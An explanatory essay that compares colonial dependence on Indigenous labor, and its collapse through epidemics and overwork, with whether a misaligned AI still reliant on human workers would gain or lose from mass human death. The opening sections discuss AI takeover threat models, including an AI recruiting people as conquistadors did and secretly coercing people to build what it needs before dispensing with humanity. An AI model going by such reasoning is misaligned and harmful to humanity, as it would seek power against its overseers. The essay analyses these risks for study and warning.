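# Colonial epidemics, lost labor, and whether an AI that needs human workers could afford mass human death

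## What is the comparison between colonial labor and AI's need for people?

In the sixteenth century, Spain and Portugal founded colonies in the Americas whose farms, mines and sugar mills depended on Indigenous labor. During the same decades, epidemics, overwork and violence killed a large share of these workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) also depends on human labor, because people build and repair the power plants, data centers and chip factories it needs. Part of their skill is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have not written down. Some writers on AI fear that a very capable system could one day act against human interests. The colonial history raises the question of whether such a system would harm itself by killing large numbers of people while it still needed human workers.

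### How colonists obtained labor

The encomienda was a royal grant that gave a colonist, the encomendero, the labor or tribute of a named group of Indigenous people, whose communities kept their land. Officials measured a grant in tributaries, the Indigenous adults they counted as owing tribute. The group's own leaders chose who would work and collected the tribute, which might be metal, maize, wheat or pork, and anyone who resisted risked severe punishment. The encomendero owed the group protection and instruction in the Catholic faith. Although these people were legally free vassals of the crown, many lived in conditions close to slavery, and the crown had trouble enforcing its rules from across the ocean. Encomenderos rebelled and killed Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy of Peru, when he tried to apply the New Laws of 1542, which aimed to phase out the grants.

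The repartimiento was a rotating labor draft run by colonial officials. In New Spain (colonial Mexico), it largely replaced labor under the encomienda. Indigenous towns owed turns of work to the crown, whose officials assigned the workers to employers. Miners and farmers who wanted workers applied each week to a district magistrate or a special judge. The town's own officers assembled the men whose turn it was, and a Spanish official led them to the job. Employers had to pay wages, which the men could use to pay their tribute. The law allowed officials to take only about 7 to 10 percent of a town's adult men at any one time.

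The labor draft in the Andes was called the mita. Spanish officials adapted it from the mit'a, the Inca state's system of rotating labor, and Francisco de Toledo, a later viceroy of Peru, organized it to supply the mines. Communities had to send men to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and their own lords had to find the men. Toledo's rules included some protection against overwork, but mine owners kept demanding high quotas. Men who could afford it paid their lords or the employers to get out of the draft.

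Colonists also bought people outright. An asiento was a contract with the Spanish crown to deliver enslaved Africans to its colonies. In Brazil, Portuguese planters put enslaved people to work on the engenho, a sugar mill and its plantation. To the colonists, enslaved Africans were substitute labor, meaning workers or machines that can take over when the original workforce dies.

### Misaligned AI, takeover and self-sufficiency

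A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train systems on measurable scores that stand in for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to raise the score that defeat its purpose. Misalignment is more worrying in more powerful systems, because electricity, computing hardware and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AI would have a reason to acquire them.

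An AI takeover would mean that AI systems gained control of the world against human wishes. This could happen without anyone dying, for example if a system governed through threats or through institutions that had come to rely on it.

The clearest definition of self-sufficient AI comes from Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world. In January 2026, she proposed it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a label people were already disputing for existing systems. Under her definition, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep copying itself indefinitely with its chips, its power supply, the industry behind both, and the robots that maintain that industry.

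Passing the test takes a great deal of physical work. To keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace power equipment and buildings. To multiply, they would at some point need to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Cotra judged that AI systems clearly lacked these abilities when she wrote, but she thought it more likely than not that a self-sufficient population would exist within ten years.

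Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as skill. Suppose an AI system could in principle run every power station through robots, but people still staffed the stations because nobody had installed the robots. If everyone then died, the system might not build and install the robots before the grid failed. Cotra also expects a period in which AI systems and robots do most of the work, a few people still perform scattered tasks, and nobody can be sure how replaceable those people are.

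### The argument in steps

The argument that links the colonial case to the AI case has a short form:

1. A stronger party lives on labor that a weaker party performs.
2. Mass death in the weaker party removes that labor.
3. Mass death in the weaker party therefore harms the stronger party.

In the colonial version, encomenderos, mine owners and planters are the stronger party and Indigenous workers the weaker one. In the AI version, the stronger party is a powerful misaligned AI that depends on the work of electricians, chip engineers, miners and many others. Mass human death means the death of a large share of humanity, not extinction, so some labor remains and the stronger party may be able to make do with it.

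If a labor draft could take at most a tenth of a town's adult men at a time, a town with 1,000 of them could send 100. If 600 died, it could send only 40. An employer who needed 100 workers would have to find the other 60 elsewhere, break the rule and take more of the survivors, or produce less.

How much the deaths harm the employer, if at all, depends on which of these options he has. The three steps leave out the condition that substitute labor is unavailable, slow to arrive, or more expensive than the labor it replaces. A planter who can buy new workers at a tolerable price may keep his profits after the old ones die, and an AI with enough capable robots might not need human workers at all. The steps also omit what the stronger party can gain from the deaths, such as vacant land or an end to resistance. A full accounting would weigh those gains against the lost work.

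### Later cost and prior restraint

People who accept the argument may draw either of two conclusions. One is that the stronger party later suffers from losing the workers. The other is that it foresees this loss and so prevents the deaths, or refrains from causing them. The first can be true while the second is false. A mine owner may realize how much he needed the workers only after they have died and his mine stands idle.

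For the loss of workers to restrain the stronger party, that party must also see the loss coming in time to act and be able to stop the deaths, which an encomendero facing smallpox mostly could not do. The loss must also fall on whoever makes the decision. If one encomendero works his tributaries to death and goes home rich, the colonists who stay behind bear the shortage. Even a party that foresees the whole loss and will bear all of it may go ahead if it values what it gains from the deaths more than what it loses.

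*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees to show that one party can be vastly more powerful than another and still have a selfish interest in its survival. People could wipe out bees, which are a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but have no incentive to do so. The paper argues that people now have a positive reason to keep bees alive and protect them from other threats, because they understand pollination. The example also shows the need for foresight, since losing bees would have harmed crops long before anyone knew enough to have this reason to protect them.

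Cotra writes that if AI systems killed everyone before they could manage without people, they would "be taking themselves down with us." This gives a system reason to hold back only if it recognizes the danger and cares about its own survival, or about some goal that requires it. Even then, it might only delay. A system that wanted people gone could first work toward self-sufficiency, and Cotra notes that it might manipulate or coerce some people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. She also finds it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. She therefore warns against waiting until self-sufficient AI has obviously arrived before putting safeguards in place.

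Her remark concerns extinction and doesn't address what an AI would lose if half or nine tenths of humanity died. The colonial record is most relevant to losses like these, where many people die but some survive.

### Conquest as an analogy for AI

Comparisons between AI and colonial conquest are fairly common, but most are about how a small force can defeat a much larger one, not about the need for labor. The best known is a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) about three commanders of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro took the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

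In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on that post, Kokotajlo argued that an AI could start small and take over by recruiting people as it went, as the conquistadors did. He was rejecting the view that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would need some god-like advantage, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He said the conquistadors had no such advantage. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and they were nearly wiped out several times. They won by persuading people to obey them. Each victory brought allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals often changed sides, until, by his account, 98 percent of Cortés's army was Indigenous.

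Kokotajlo and his critics both treat epidemics as something that may have helped the conquerors win. In his narrative, smallpox kills many on all sides and spreads chaos while Cortés gathers his forces against the Aztec capital. Readers who disagreed with him about the conquests mostly argued that he had given disease too little credit for the Spanish victories. The dispute does not cover the loss to colonists who later wanted living workers. The closest point comes in the discussion below Kokotajlo's talk, where a commenter points out that the Spanish at first governed through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labor. The commenter uses this to explain how so few people could rule so many.

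*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026), a much longer catalogue of parallels, pairs thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with historical cases. Its author wrote it with extensive help from an AI system. Its examples of takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese trading forts and the British colonization of Australia. Pizarro's capture of the emperor Atahualpa, for example, illustrates how an invader can seize a few critical positions of power and then use a society's own chain of command for the invader's purposes.

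The same catalogue discusses forced labor mostly in a section on suffering. Its examples of systems that turn human misery into output and are very hard to dismantle are the Congo Free State, whose agents extracted rubber under brutal quotas, and the Caribbean sugar plantations. It lists demographic collapse in the Congo among the atrocities but does not discuss how the collapse affected the people who ran the quotas. Its account of the plantations is evidence against assuming that exploiters will spare the workers they need. Planters used up enslaved lives at a horrific rate, and the system lasted because it stayed profitable.

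The literature on AI's dependence on human work rarely mentions colonial labor. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, a Live Science article for general readers, points out that people already spend their days building server farms, expanding chip production and finding new sources of power, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them. This argument assumes that a superintelligence would spare people because they are useful, and that they will stay useful.

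Of the published texts, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, an early 2026 post on Noahpinion by the economics writer Noah Smith, comes closest to connecting colonial labor with AI's need for people. Smith imagines an AI that controls its entire production chain, including mining, refining, chip fabrication, data centers and robot manufacturing. Such an AI "could then safely dispense with humanity," which he calls a very direct analogy to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. He writes that AI will still need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come.

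Smith's settlers correspond to an AI that no longer needs people. Smith does not discuss the encomenderos of Mexico and Peru, who lived off Indigenous labor and would correspond to an AI that still needs people. No published work appears to compare the colonists' loss of Indigenous workers with AI's need for human ones, so the labor argument has to be drawn from histories of the colonies and writing on AI's dependence on people, which rarely refer to each other.

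In his full essay, which Asia Times republished, Smith says a robot uprising is some way off, partly because AI still needs people. He ranks a human terrorist using AI to design and release engineered viruses as the greatest danger. AI's need for people would not prevent such an attack, because a person would be the one deciding to cause the deaths.

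## How many Indigenous workers died, and was disease the cause?

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, so any figure for the deaths depends on an estimate of how many people lived there then. *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, by the Italian demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003), cites estimates for the whole hemisphere ranging from 8.4 million to 112.6 million. In a 2005 lecture, *La catastrofe non era un destino*, he suggested that the population was 30 or 40 million and had fallen to fewer than 10 million by the early 1600s.

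The estimate of the starting population also affects what historians blame for the deaths. If tens of millions died within a few decades, a few thousand Spaniards cannot have killed them all by violence and overwork, and epidemics look like the only possible cause. If the population was small, each person had to do far more to feed and serve the colonists, and deaths from hunger and exhaustion are more plausible. Livi Bacci thinks high estimates have led historians to put too much weight on disease.

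### Hispaniola before the smallpox

Spaniards first settled on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Historians call its people the Taíno, and estimates of their number in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, partly because the earliest figures came from men who had reasons to exaggerate. Columbus wanted to impress his patrons, as the historian Kevin Fernlund notes in *The Myth of Millions*. Bartolomé de las Casas, the friar who campaigned against the encomienda, put the number in the millions to condemn the settlers, and he did not reach the island until 1502. The modern scholars Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah proposed the figure of 8 million, and critics attacked both their statistics and their use of the sources.

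Livi Bacci estimated the island's population in several ways. He calculated how many people its crops could feed and how many miners it would have taken to produce the recorded gold. He also used a 1514 list of 362 caciques, or hereditary chiefs. If there had been about as many chiefs twenty years earlier, each with a village of 700 people, for example, the island would have held about 250,000. He concluded that the population was most likely 200,000 to 300,000, and that figures below 100,000 or above 400,000 were improbable.

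Later figures are firmer, because the colonists wanted to know how many workers they had to share out.

| Year | Taíno on Hispaniola | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1492 | 200,000–300,000 | Livi Bacci's estimate |
| 1508 | 60,000 | Figure reported by Las Casas |
| 1510 | Under 34,000 | Count for a distribution of workers |
| 1514 | About 26,000 | Count for a distribution of workers |
| After 1519 | A few thousand | Livi Bacci's estimate |
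| 1548 | Under 500 | Estimate by the chronicler Oviedo |

Officials sorted the people in the 1514 count on Hispaniola by age and ability to work. Noble David Cook's *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (2002) gives the total as 25,303, of whom only 1,592 were young children. Livi Bacci puts the share of people under 14 at a tenth, which is typical of a population in steep decline. His estimate of the 1492 population implies that about nine in ten of the Taíno were gone by 1514, four years before the first well-documented smallpox outbreak.

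The Taíno did not die out completely, though many histories say they did. Writers have often quoted a letter in which Las Casas seems to say that the islands were totally depopulated, but the full sentence shows that Spaniards still held Taínos in encomienda (Smithsonian Magazine, 2019). Other Taínos had children with Spaniards, Africans and people from other islands. DNA research puts average Taíno ancestry today at about 14 percent in Puerto Rico, 6 percent in the Dominican Republic and 4 percent in Cuba (reported in Zimmer, 2020).

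### What ancient DNA adds

In *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (2020), Daniel Fernandes and colleagues analyzed the genomes of 174 people who lived in the Caribbean and Venezuela between about 3,100 and 400 years ago. They estimated the effective population size, which is roughly the number of parents in an idealized, randomly mating population that would produce the same genetic patterns. Two people with long identical stretches of DNA share a recent ancestor, and such pairs are common only when there are few possible parents. The team found 19 pairs of cousins whose members were buried on different islands.

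The upper estimate of effective population size for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together was between 1,530 and 8,150 people. The actual population is unlikely to be more than ten times the effective size, so the two islands probably had at most between 15,000 and 82,000 people. Popular Archaeology's *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people* reports the research team's own range as about 10,000 to 50,000.

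Fernlund converts this into about 30,000 people on Hispaniola in 1492, which is hard to reconcile with the colonial counts. With 26,000 people in 1514, the island would have lost only 4,000 in 22 years, yet in 1514 it had hardly any children and settlers were complaining that their workers were dying out. Slavers had brought in captives from other islands by then, which could have raised the later totals, but nobody knows by how much.

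The genetic method is also limited because it describes dozens of generations before the sampled people lived, so it could miss rapid growth shortly before 1492, and because the tenfold multiplier is a rule of thumb. *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size* (2023) tested another method on some of the same data. For people from the southeast of what is now the Dominican Republic, its estimates of recent population size roughly match the earlier ones. However, it finds growth in the wider Caribbean sample and warns that population structure may explain part of the apparent decline in the southeast. The DNA evidence makes a population in the millions very hard to defend. It also casts doubt on Livi Bacci's range, though the colonial counts suggest that 30,000 is too low.

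### Overwork or disease?

In 1517 the Jeronymite friars governing Hispaniola for the crown questioned settlers, clergy and officials about the condition of the Taíno. According to Livi Bacci, the people who debated the deaths in those years all blamed the hunger for gold and the encomienda. Spaniards sent a third of the able-bodied men to the mines for up to ten months a year and fed them too little, while other Taíno had to grow the miners' food. Officials moved people between districts and split the followers of one chief among several encomenderos. Husbands and wives lived apart, and Spaniards took Taíno women as concubines. In two towns there were only eight Taíno women for every ten men. Many people fled to the mountains, where food was scarce, and others killed themselves or died in revolts.

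In 1502 a new governor brought 2,500 colonists, which raised the Spanish population to around 3,000. Livi Bacci's deliberately simple model of the burden assumes that 150,000 Taíno were left, that each could grow enough food for one person, and that each Spaniard used three times as much. The Spaniards would take 9,000 Taíno rations, and 12,000 Taíno in the mines would grow nothing, so the island would be 21,000 rations short. If the miners ate normally, and so did the farmers who fed the miners and the Spaniards, everyone else would have about 18 percent less food. Livi Bacci's own formula gives 36 percent, but it counts the supporting farmers' meals as an additional loss.

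With 1.5 million Taíno, the same shortage would reduce everyone else's food by less than 2 percent. With Fernlund's figure of 30,000, the Spaniards would eat 30 percent of the food the island could grow. Fernlund treats the DNA result as evidence for disease, but under this model a small population makes hunger and overwork more plausible causes. Livi Bacci calls his exercise purely theoretical, and it depends on guesses about how much the Spaniards ate.

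Cook argues that epidemic disease may have arrived much earlier than 1518. His main evidence is a report by Columbus that surfaced in the 1980s. Columbus had taken several islanders to Spain to train as interpreters, and they sailed home with his second fleet in September 1493. He wrote that he put one ashore on Hispaniola and that others had died of smallpox around the time the fleet left Cádiz. The fleet's physician reported that five of the seven interpreters died on the way and the other two barely survived. If the interpreters had all caught smallpox in the same week, they would have stopped being contagious before the two-month voyage ended. But they could have infected one another in turn or passed the virus to young Europeans on board, and it might also have survived on clothing.

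Cook acknowledges that no document mentions smallpox among the Taíno in 1493 or 1494. He suggests that the Spaniards were too ill and hungry to describe the illnesses of others, and that they considered smallpox an ordinary childhood disease. Many Taíno certainly died in those years. In 1495 Columbus wrote that need and hunger had killed more than two thirds of the people of Cibao, a gold-bearing region. Cook thinks an epidemic could have caused some of this hunger, because sick people cannot plant or harvest.

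Cook is more skeptical of other early diagnoses. The medical historian Francisco Guerra argued that eight sows, which the fleet had picked up in the Canary Islands, brought swine flu to Hispaniola. Cook replies that the early accounts do not mention catarrh, the word Spaniards would have used for flu symptoms. Guerra later suggested typhus, which body lice spread. Cook doubts it would have killed very many Taíno, because they bathed often and wore little clothing.

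The testimony of Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish official, at the 1517 inquiry is better evidence for disease. He said that most of the Taíno women who had married Spaniards were dead, although they ate well and did no hard labor, and that villages without mines were losing as many people as the miners were. If he was right, overwork cannot explain all the deaths. But he wanted to keep the encomienda, so he had a reason to say that the Taíno would die however well the colonists treated them. Pedro Mexía, a Franciscan at the same inquiry, predicted that the 20,000 Taíno he thought remained would grow to 100,000 in twenty years if they were free, and would fall to fewer than 2,000 if they stayed in encomienda.

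Livi Bacci finds it strange that no friar, official or settler recorded a deadly epidemic on the island before 1518. When smallpox broke out that December, the Jeronymites reported to the king within weeks that almost a third of the Taíno had died. This makes it harder to believe that colonists would have ignored an earlier outbreak on the same scale. Infections no doubt killed many people before then, but hunger, overwork and the breakup of families probably account for most of the loss. The historian Andrés Reséndez goes further in *The Other Slavery* (2016), arguing that up to about 1550, slavery, overwork and famine killed more Indigenous people in the Caribbean than smallpox, influenza and malaria did.

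### How forced labor and disease worked together

Even a terrible disease becomes less destructive when it returns, because many survivors of the first outbreak are immune. Livi Bacci describes an extreme case in which smallpox infects everyone in a population of 1,000 and kills half of them. The 500 survivors are immune for life, so when the disease returns ten years later, it can infect only the children born since, who make up a third of the population. It again kills half of those it infects, leaving 417 people. If the disease came back every ten years, 202 people would be left after the sixth outbreak, fifty years after the first. If it killed 30 percent of those infected instead of half, 415 would be left.

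Hispaniola's decline was faster than this, and smallpox alone would not explain it even if the virus had arrived in 1493. The example also assumes that the population holds steady between outbreaks, but a population with plenty of births can make up some of its losses in ten years. Forced labor reduced births because it kept men away from their wives for months at a time and Spaniards took Indigenous women into their own households.

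Hard labor and poor food also weakened people before they fell ill. The friar Las Casas wrote that in Cuba, hunger and overwork left nursing mothers without milk and that 7,000 infants died in three months. He was relaying a figure someone else had sent to the king, and the introduction to Virginia Tech's *Las Casas Berating the Spaniards* advises readers to keep Las Casas's perspective in mind.

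Gathering people together made it easier for disease to spread. Shortly before the 1518 outbreak, the Jeronymites had moved Taíno into about thirty new villages, partly to protect them. Disease then caused more hunger because fewer people were healthy enough to work the fields. Colonists could also make up for dead workers by demanding more from survivors.

### Central Mexico

Population estimates for central Mexico also differ widely. Cook and Borah calculated that about 28 million people lived there before the conquest and fewer than 3 million in 1568. Fernlund prefers an estimate of 7.5 million in 1518, falling to 1 million in 1603. The starting figures differ almost fourfold, but the population falls by nearly nine tenths in both.

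Overwork is a weaker explanation for the decline in New Spain than for the one on Hispaniola. Livi Bacci cites an estimate that 20,000 Europeans and people of mixed descent lived in New Spain in 1570, among 3.3 million Indigenous people. Mexican farmers also produced a surplus, which their own rulers had already taxed. Even without that surplus, he calculates, feeding the colonists would have taken less than 4 percent of what the rest of the Indigenous population ate. He therefore looks to other causes, such as epidemics, for most of the decline, though he adds that labor demands could be devastating in particular places. In 1607, for example, 15,000 Indigenous people worked for eleven months in inhuman conditions on a drainage tunnel to protect Mexico City from floods.

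Smallpox struck during the conquest of the Aztec Empire, and may have struck the Andes shortly before Pizarro's conquest, but two later epidemics in Mexico, from 1545 to 1548 and from 1576 to about 1580, were probably deadlier. Speakers of Nahuatl, the most widely spoken language in central Mexico, called them *cocoliztli*, meaning pestilence. Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues (2002) estimated that the first killed 5 to 15 million people, up to 80 percent of the Indigenous population, and that the second killed 2 to 2.5 million, about half of those left. These totals rely on high estimates of the population before the conquest, and the first epidemic cannot have killed 15 million people if Fernlund's estimate of 7.5 million is right.

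The cause of the two epidemics is still uncertain. Witnesses described high fever, jaundice and bleeding from the nose. Acuña-Soto and colleagues proposed a viral hemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, which rodents spread to people during a severe drought. Åshild Vågene and colleagues (2018) found a different candidate, *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a typhoid-like fever. They found its DNA in the teeth of ten people buried in a cemetery from the 1545 epidemic at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a town in Oaxaca, but not in people buried in the town before the Spanish arrived.

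Paratyphi C can kill, and its presence in the blood vessels of the teeth means that the infection had reached the victims' bloodstream. But the evidence comes from one town, Teposcolula, and the people there may have had more than one infection. The method detects only DNA, so it would miss RNA viruses, which include most viruses that cause hemorrhagic fever. The study also provides no direct evidence about the epidemic of 1576.

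If the cause was *Salmonella*, living conditions probably mattered a great deal, because it spreads through contaminated food and water. Hunger and the crowding of people into new towns would have made both outbreaks worse. Livi Bacci points out that typhus is similar, since in Europe it usually accompanied war, forced migration and famine. For diseases like these, the explanation has to include both the germ and colonial rule.

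### The Andes and coastal Brazil

In *Demographic Collapse* (1981), Noble David Cook estimated that Peru's Indigenous population fell from about 9 million in 1520 to 1.3 million in 1570 and to between 600,000 and 700,000 in 1620. The 1520 figure is very uncertain because he had to work backward from later Spanish records. Livi Bacci cites a figure of 1.5 million in about 1580 for a wider area that included Quito and the province of Charcas, where Potosí lay.

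The Potosí mita began only in the 1570s. If Cook's estimates are even roughly right, most of the decline had already happened by then, so the mita cannot have caused it, though it may well have slowed the recovery. Each year the draft took about a seventh of the adult men from the provinces it covered, around 13,500 in all, and many traveled for weeks to reach the mines. Some died there, and others never went home. Men could also escape the draft by moving to another community, where officials listed them as outsiders who did not owe mita service. Tribute rolls in the drafted provinces therefore shrank through flight as well as death, which makes them a poor guide to how many people had died.

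In Brazil, the best-known losses came in 1562 and 1563, when smallpox and measles struck the coast around Bahia. The Portuguese governor, Mem de Sá, and Jesuit missionaries had recently gathered thousands of people into mission villages there, which helped the infections spread. According to contemporary reports, about 30,000 people under Portuguese control died within a few months. Famine followed because too few people were left to tend the crops, and some survivors sold themselves or their relatives into slavery for food.

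Nobody can say what share of coastal Brazil's Indigenous population died, because no reliable count exists from before the Portuguese came. Death also accounts for only part of the population's decline. Livi Bacci notes that large numbers of Indigenous people had children with the Portuguese or took up their way of life, and that in Ceará, in the northeast, many leaders of mission villages received land grants and became ranchers.

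## What did the deaths do to the encomienda and the mines?

An encomendero's income was roughly the number of his tributaries multiplied by what each owed. Suppose he had 1,000 tributaries who each owed goods worth one peso a year, and their number fell by 4 percent a year. He would have about 500 tributaries after 17 years and about 360 after 25, when his income would be about 360 pesos. To keep collecting 1,000 pesos, he would have to take nearly 2.8 pesos from each survivor.

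The Spanish made the survivors bear part of the loss. By the 1570s many communities owed a set amount of grain or money. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2026), the Spanish kept demanding tribute at the old rate after the epidemic of 1576, although fewer people were left to pay it, and Indigenous people resented this as a tax on the dead. An encomendero's income could therefore hold up for a while after an epidemic, until the survivors could pay no more or officials counted them again.

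*Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (Abad and Maurer, 2021) explains how the crown limited what an encomendero could demand. In 1536 the crown ruled that Indigenous people should not pay more than they had paid their own rulers before the conquest. In the 1540s officials began to survey communities and set tribute according to their population and products. The crown also capped the value of the goods one encomendero could collect at 2,000 pesos a year. In 1549 it forbade encomenderos to take tribute as labor, but they were slow to comply.

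Encomenderos with small grants could least withstand losses. In *Labor Systems, 1492-1850*, Monteiro counts 729 grants covering 26,289 people when officials divided Hispaniola's workers among colonists in 1514. Fewer than 12 percent of the grants held over 44 percent of the people, and the Columbus family had 1,148 people in four grants. Most colonists received about 23 each. If half of them died, a settler had 11 or 12 left, some of whom could not do heavy work. Abad and Maurer report that the average encomienda in Peru also shrank dramatically between 1570 and 1600.

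### From encomenderos to royal officials

The crown had tried to curb the encomenderos since 1523, two years after the fall of the Aztec capital, but it needed their militias to keep order, and their revolt in Peru showed the danger of threatening their grants. Garfias and Sellars (2017), in *From Conquest to Centralization*, argue that the deaths made it easier for the crown to replace them with corregidores, salaried officials who collected the tribute for the crown. The survivors were less able to organize a rebellion and had less reason to fight over land, so the crown had less need of encomenderos to control them. The encomenderos were also collecting less tribute, which left them with less to defend and less money to raise an army.

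To test this, Garfias and Sellars used a historical geographer's records to work out how many people lived in Mexican districts in 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645, and what share of each district's encomiendas the crown had taken over. They then checked whether the crown's share rose faster in districts that lost more people, allowing for fixed differences between districts and the general trend across the colony. When a district's population fell by about 60 percent, one standard deviation in their data, the crown's share was 8.4 percentage points higher.

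This comparison cannot establish cause and effect. For example, a brutal encomendero might have worked more tributaries to death and also held on to his grant more stubbornly. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for a cause of death that no encomendero could control. The *cocoliztli* epidemics tended to follow a severe drought that ended in heavy rain, and tree rings record both. When the researchers used this weather to predict which districts lost the most people, they found that the same 60 percent fall raised the crown's share by 29 percentage points.

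The larger estimate depends on the weather having affected encomiendas only through the deaths. Garfias and Sellars allow for how wet and how changeable each district's climate was, but a drought could also ruin a harvest and cut tribute where nobody died. They originally thought rodents spread the disease, but in a 2021 summary for the blog Broadstreet they say it was possibly salmonella. Drought and rain predict where the population fell in either case. Both methods suggest that the deaths sped up the crown's takeover, though by how much is uncertain.

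In Yucatán, where the Indigenous population stayed relatively dense, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. But Yucatán also had few precious metals, poor soil and a long journey to the main trade routes, so the crown had little else to offer Spaniards who settled there. Around Mexico City, by contrast, encomenderos could move into farming, trade and mining as their tribute shrank. Garfias and Sellars found that population loss had a larger effect where encomenderos had such alternatives.

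Factors other than the deaths also helped the crown. In a related paper, *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, Garfias and Sellars (2021) argue that a ruler can also take closer control of tax collection once he can better observe what there is to tax.

Encomenderos still had some power after their grants shrank. In 1610 the crown declared that vacant encomiendas would revert to it, then backed down and let the holders keep them in return for a surtax of a third of their tribute. Abad and Maurer report that between 1610 and 1631 the crown collected 121,547 of the 700,000 pesos it expected. The crown did not abolish most of the remaining encomiendas until 1718 to 1721.

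### Can employers still force workers when there are fewer of them?

Abad and Maurer explain Spanish labor policy as the crown's attempt to reward the private expeditions that conquered and settled the land, find workers for the colonies, and keep the settlers from growing strong enough to break away. The crown relied on three kinds of forced labor. It brought the encomienda over from Spain, where it had been used to reward military orders for fighting the Muslim kingdoms. In Peru it took over the Inca labor draft. Where neither supplied enough workers, colonists imported enslaved Africans.

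Abad and Maurer also argue that all three kinds of forced labor declined on the mainland as power shifted from colonial elites to Indigenous workers. Economists disagree about whether a shortage of workers should weaken forced labor. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage encourages it, because employers save more by coercing people whose wages would otherwise be high. Other scholars have argued that a shortage makes coercion harder, because workers who run away can easily find another employer or empty land.

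Suppose a free worker costs 10 pesos a month, while a forced worker costs 4 pesos in food and token pay and 3 in guards. Force then saves the employer 3 pesos. If deaths push the free wage up to 16 pesos, force saves 9, which is Domar's point. But the shortage also makes other employers more willing to hire runaways. If the cost of guarding a worker rises to 13 pesos as a result, forced labor costs 17 and the employer is better off paying the free wage. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2011 that either outcome is possible, depending on how scarce workers are and what other options they have.

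In the Valley of Mexico, officials first responded to the shortage by forcing a larger share of the men to work. In the 1560s the repartimiento labor draft took about 2 percent of the men each week, which gave 114 Spanish farms about 2,400 workers. After the epidemic of 1576 to 1581, officials had to multiply the weekly quota by five to supply the same number. If the epidemic killed about half the population, doubling the quota should have been enough, so many of the surviving men were probably dodging the draft, moving away or already working for someone else.

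The higher quotas did not last. Employers grew more abusive and workers more defiant. In 1601 the government told draftees to report to a local labor market, where they could choose their employer, but the number of workers kept falling and rural wages rose substantially. The draft was supplying almost nobody by the time New Spain abolished it for farm work in 1632, though officials kept it for the drainage works around Mexico City.

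The shortage of people cannot fully explain the decline of forced labor, because the population of New Spain began to grow again after about 1640 and forced labor did not recover with it. Abad and Maurer attribute this to the growth of towns and farms, which gave workers other places to go, and to resistance from workers. In 1759, for example, while reopening the silver mines at Real del Monte, Pedro Romero de Terreros got permission to draft up to a tenth of the men within 30 miles. Draftees were useful for digging tunnels, because an overseer could check that each man had filled ten bags with rock. But skilled miners refused to work beside them, and Romero soon stopped using the draft.

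In 1766 Romero tried to change how free miners received their share of the ore. They went on strike and then rose in armed revolt, and the government in Mexico City sent soldiers to put it down. He could no longer rely on the labor draft, but the state would still use force against the men he hired.

### Who gained from the shortage of workers?

Some survivors earned more. In *Between conquest and independence*, Arroyo Abad, Davies and van Zanden (2012) compared wages with the cost of living in what are now Mexico, Peru, Bolivia, Colombia, Chile and Argentina from about 1530 to 1820. They accounted for living costs because plentiful silver made both wages and prices high in the colonies. In Mexico, Bolivia and Argentina, real wages were far above subsistence and in some cases comparable to those in northwestern Europe. They attribute Mexico's high wages to the deaths after the conquest and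 Bolivia's to the demand for workers at Potosí. Argentina had few people even before the Spanish came.

Peru does not fit a simple rule that deaths raise wages. Its Indigenous population fell by more than nine tenths between 1520 and 1620, on Noble David Cook's estimates, yet real wages were much lower than in Mexico and rose above subsistence only in the first half of the eighteenth century. Arroyo Abad and colleagues suggest that depopulation followed a different pattern there. The labor draft may also have held wages down, but Bolivia had the largest draft and high wages.

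Wage records also cover only people who worked for wages. A villager who paid a dead neighbor's share of the tribute, or served in a labor draft, may have gained nothing from high wages in the city.

Spanish landowners gained as well. When tribute no longer supported them, many colonists began growing food, since the remaining Indigenous farmers could not produce enough for Mexico City. They built up haciendas, large estates with their own workers, partly on land that the dead had left. *Labor scarcity, land tenure, and historical legacy* (Sellars and Alix-Garcia, 2018) argues that the population collapse helped a class of large landowners emerge and dominate Mexico for centuries.

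The population collapse helped landowners get both land and workers. They could ask the colonial government for unused land, much of which epidemics had emptied. Officials freed more land by moving survivors into new settlements. Where many people survived, communities could challenge a Spaniard's claim in court, and the case could be long and expensive. Landowners also had a reason to take more land than they meant to farm, because families who lost their fields had to work for someone, and the nearest employer was often the man who had taken their land.

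Sellars and Alix-Garcia tested this with data on about 1,030 Mexican municipalities. Between 1570 and 1650, the number of tributaries fell by more than 70 percent in the average district. Like Garfias and Sellars, they used tree rings to isolate the part of the loss that followed from the weather, in this case a drought in the early 1570s followed by heavy rain around the 1576 epidemic. In municipalities where the population had fallen one standard deviation more steeply, the share of rural people living on estates in 1900 was about 7 percentage points higher. These municipalities were also 14 percentage points more likely to have an above-average density of estates.

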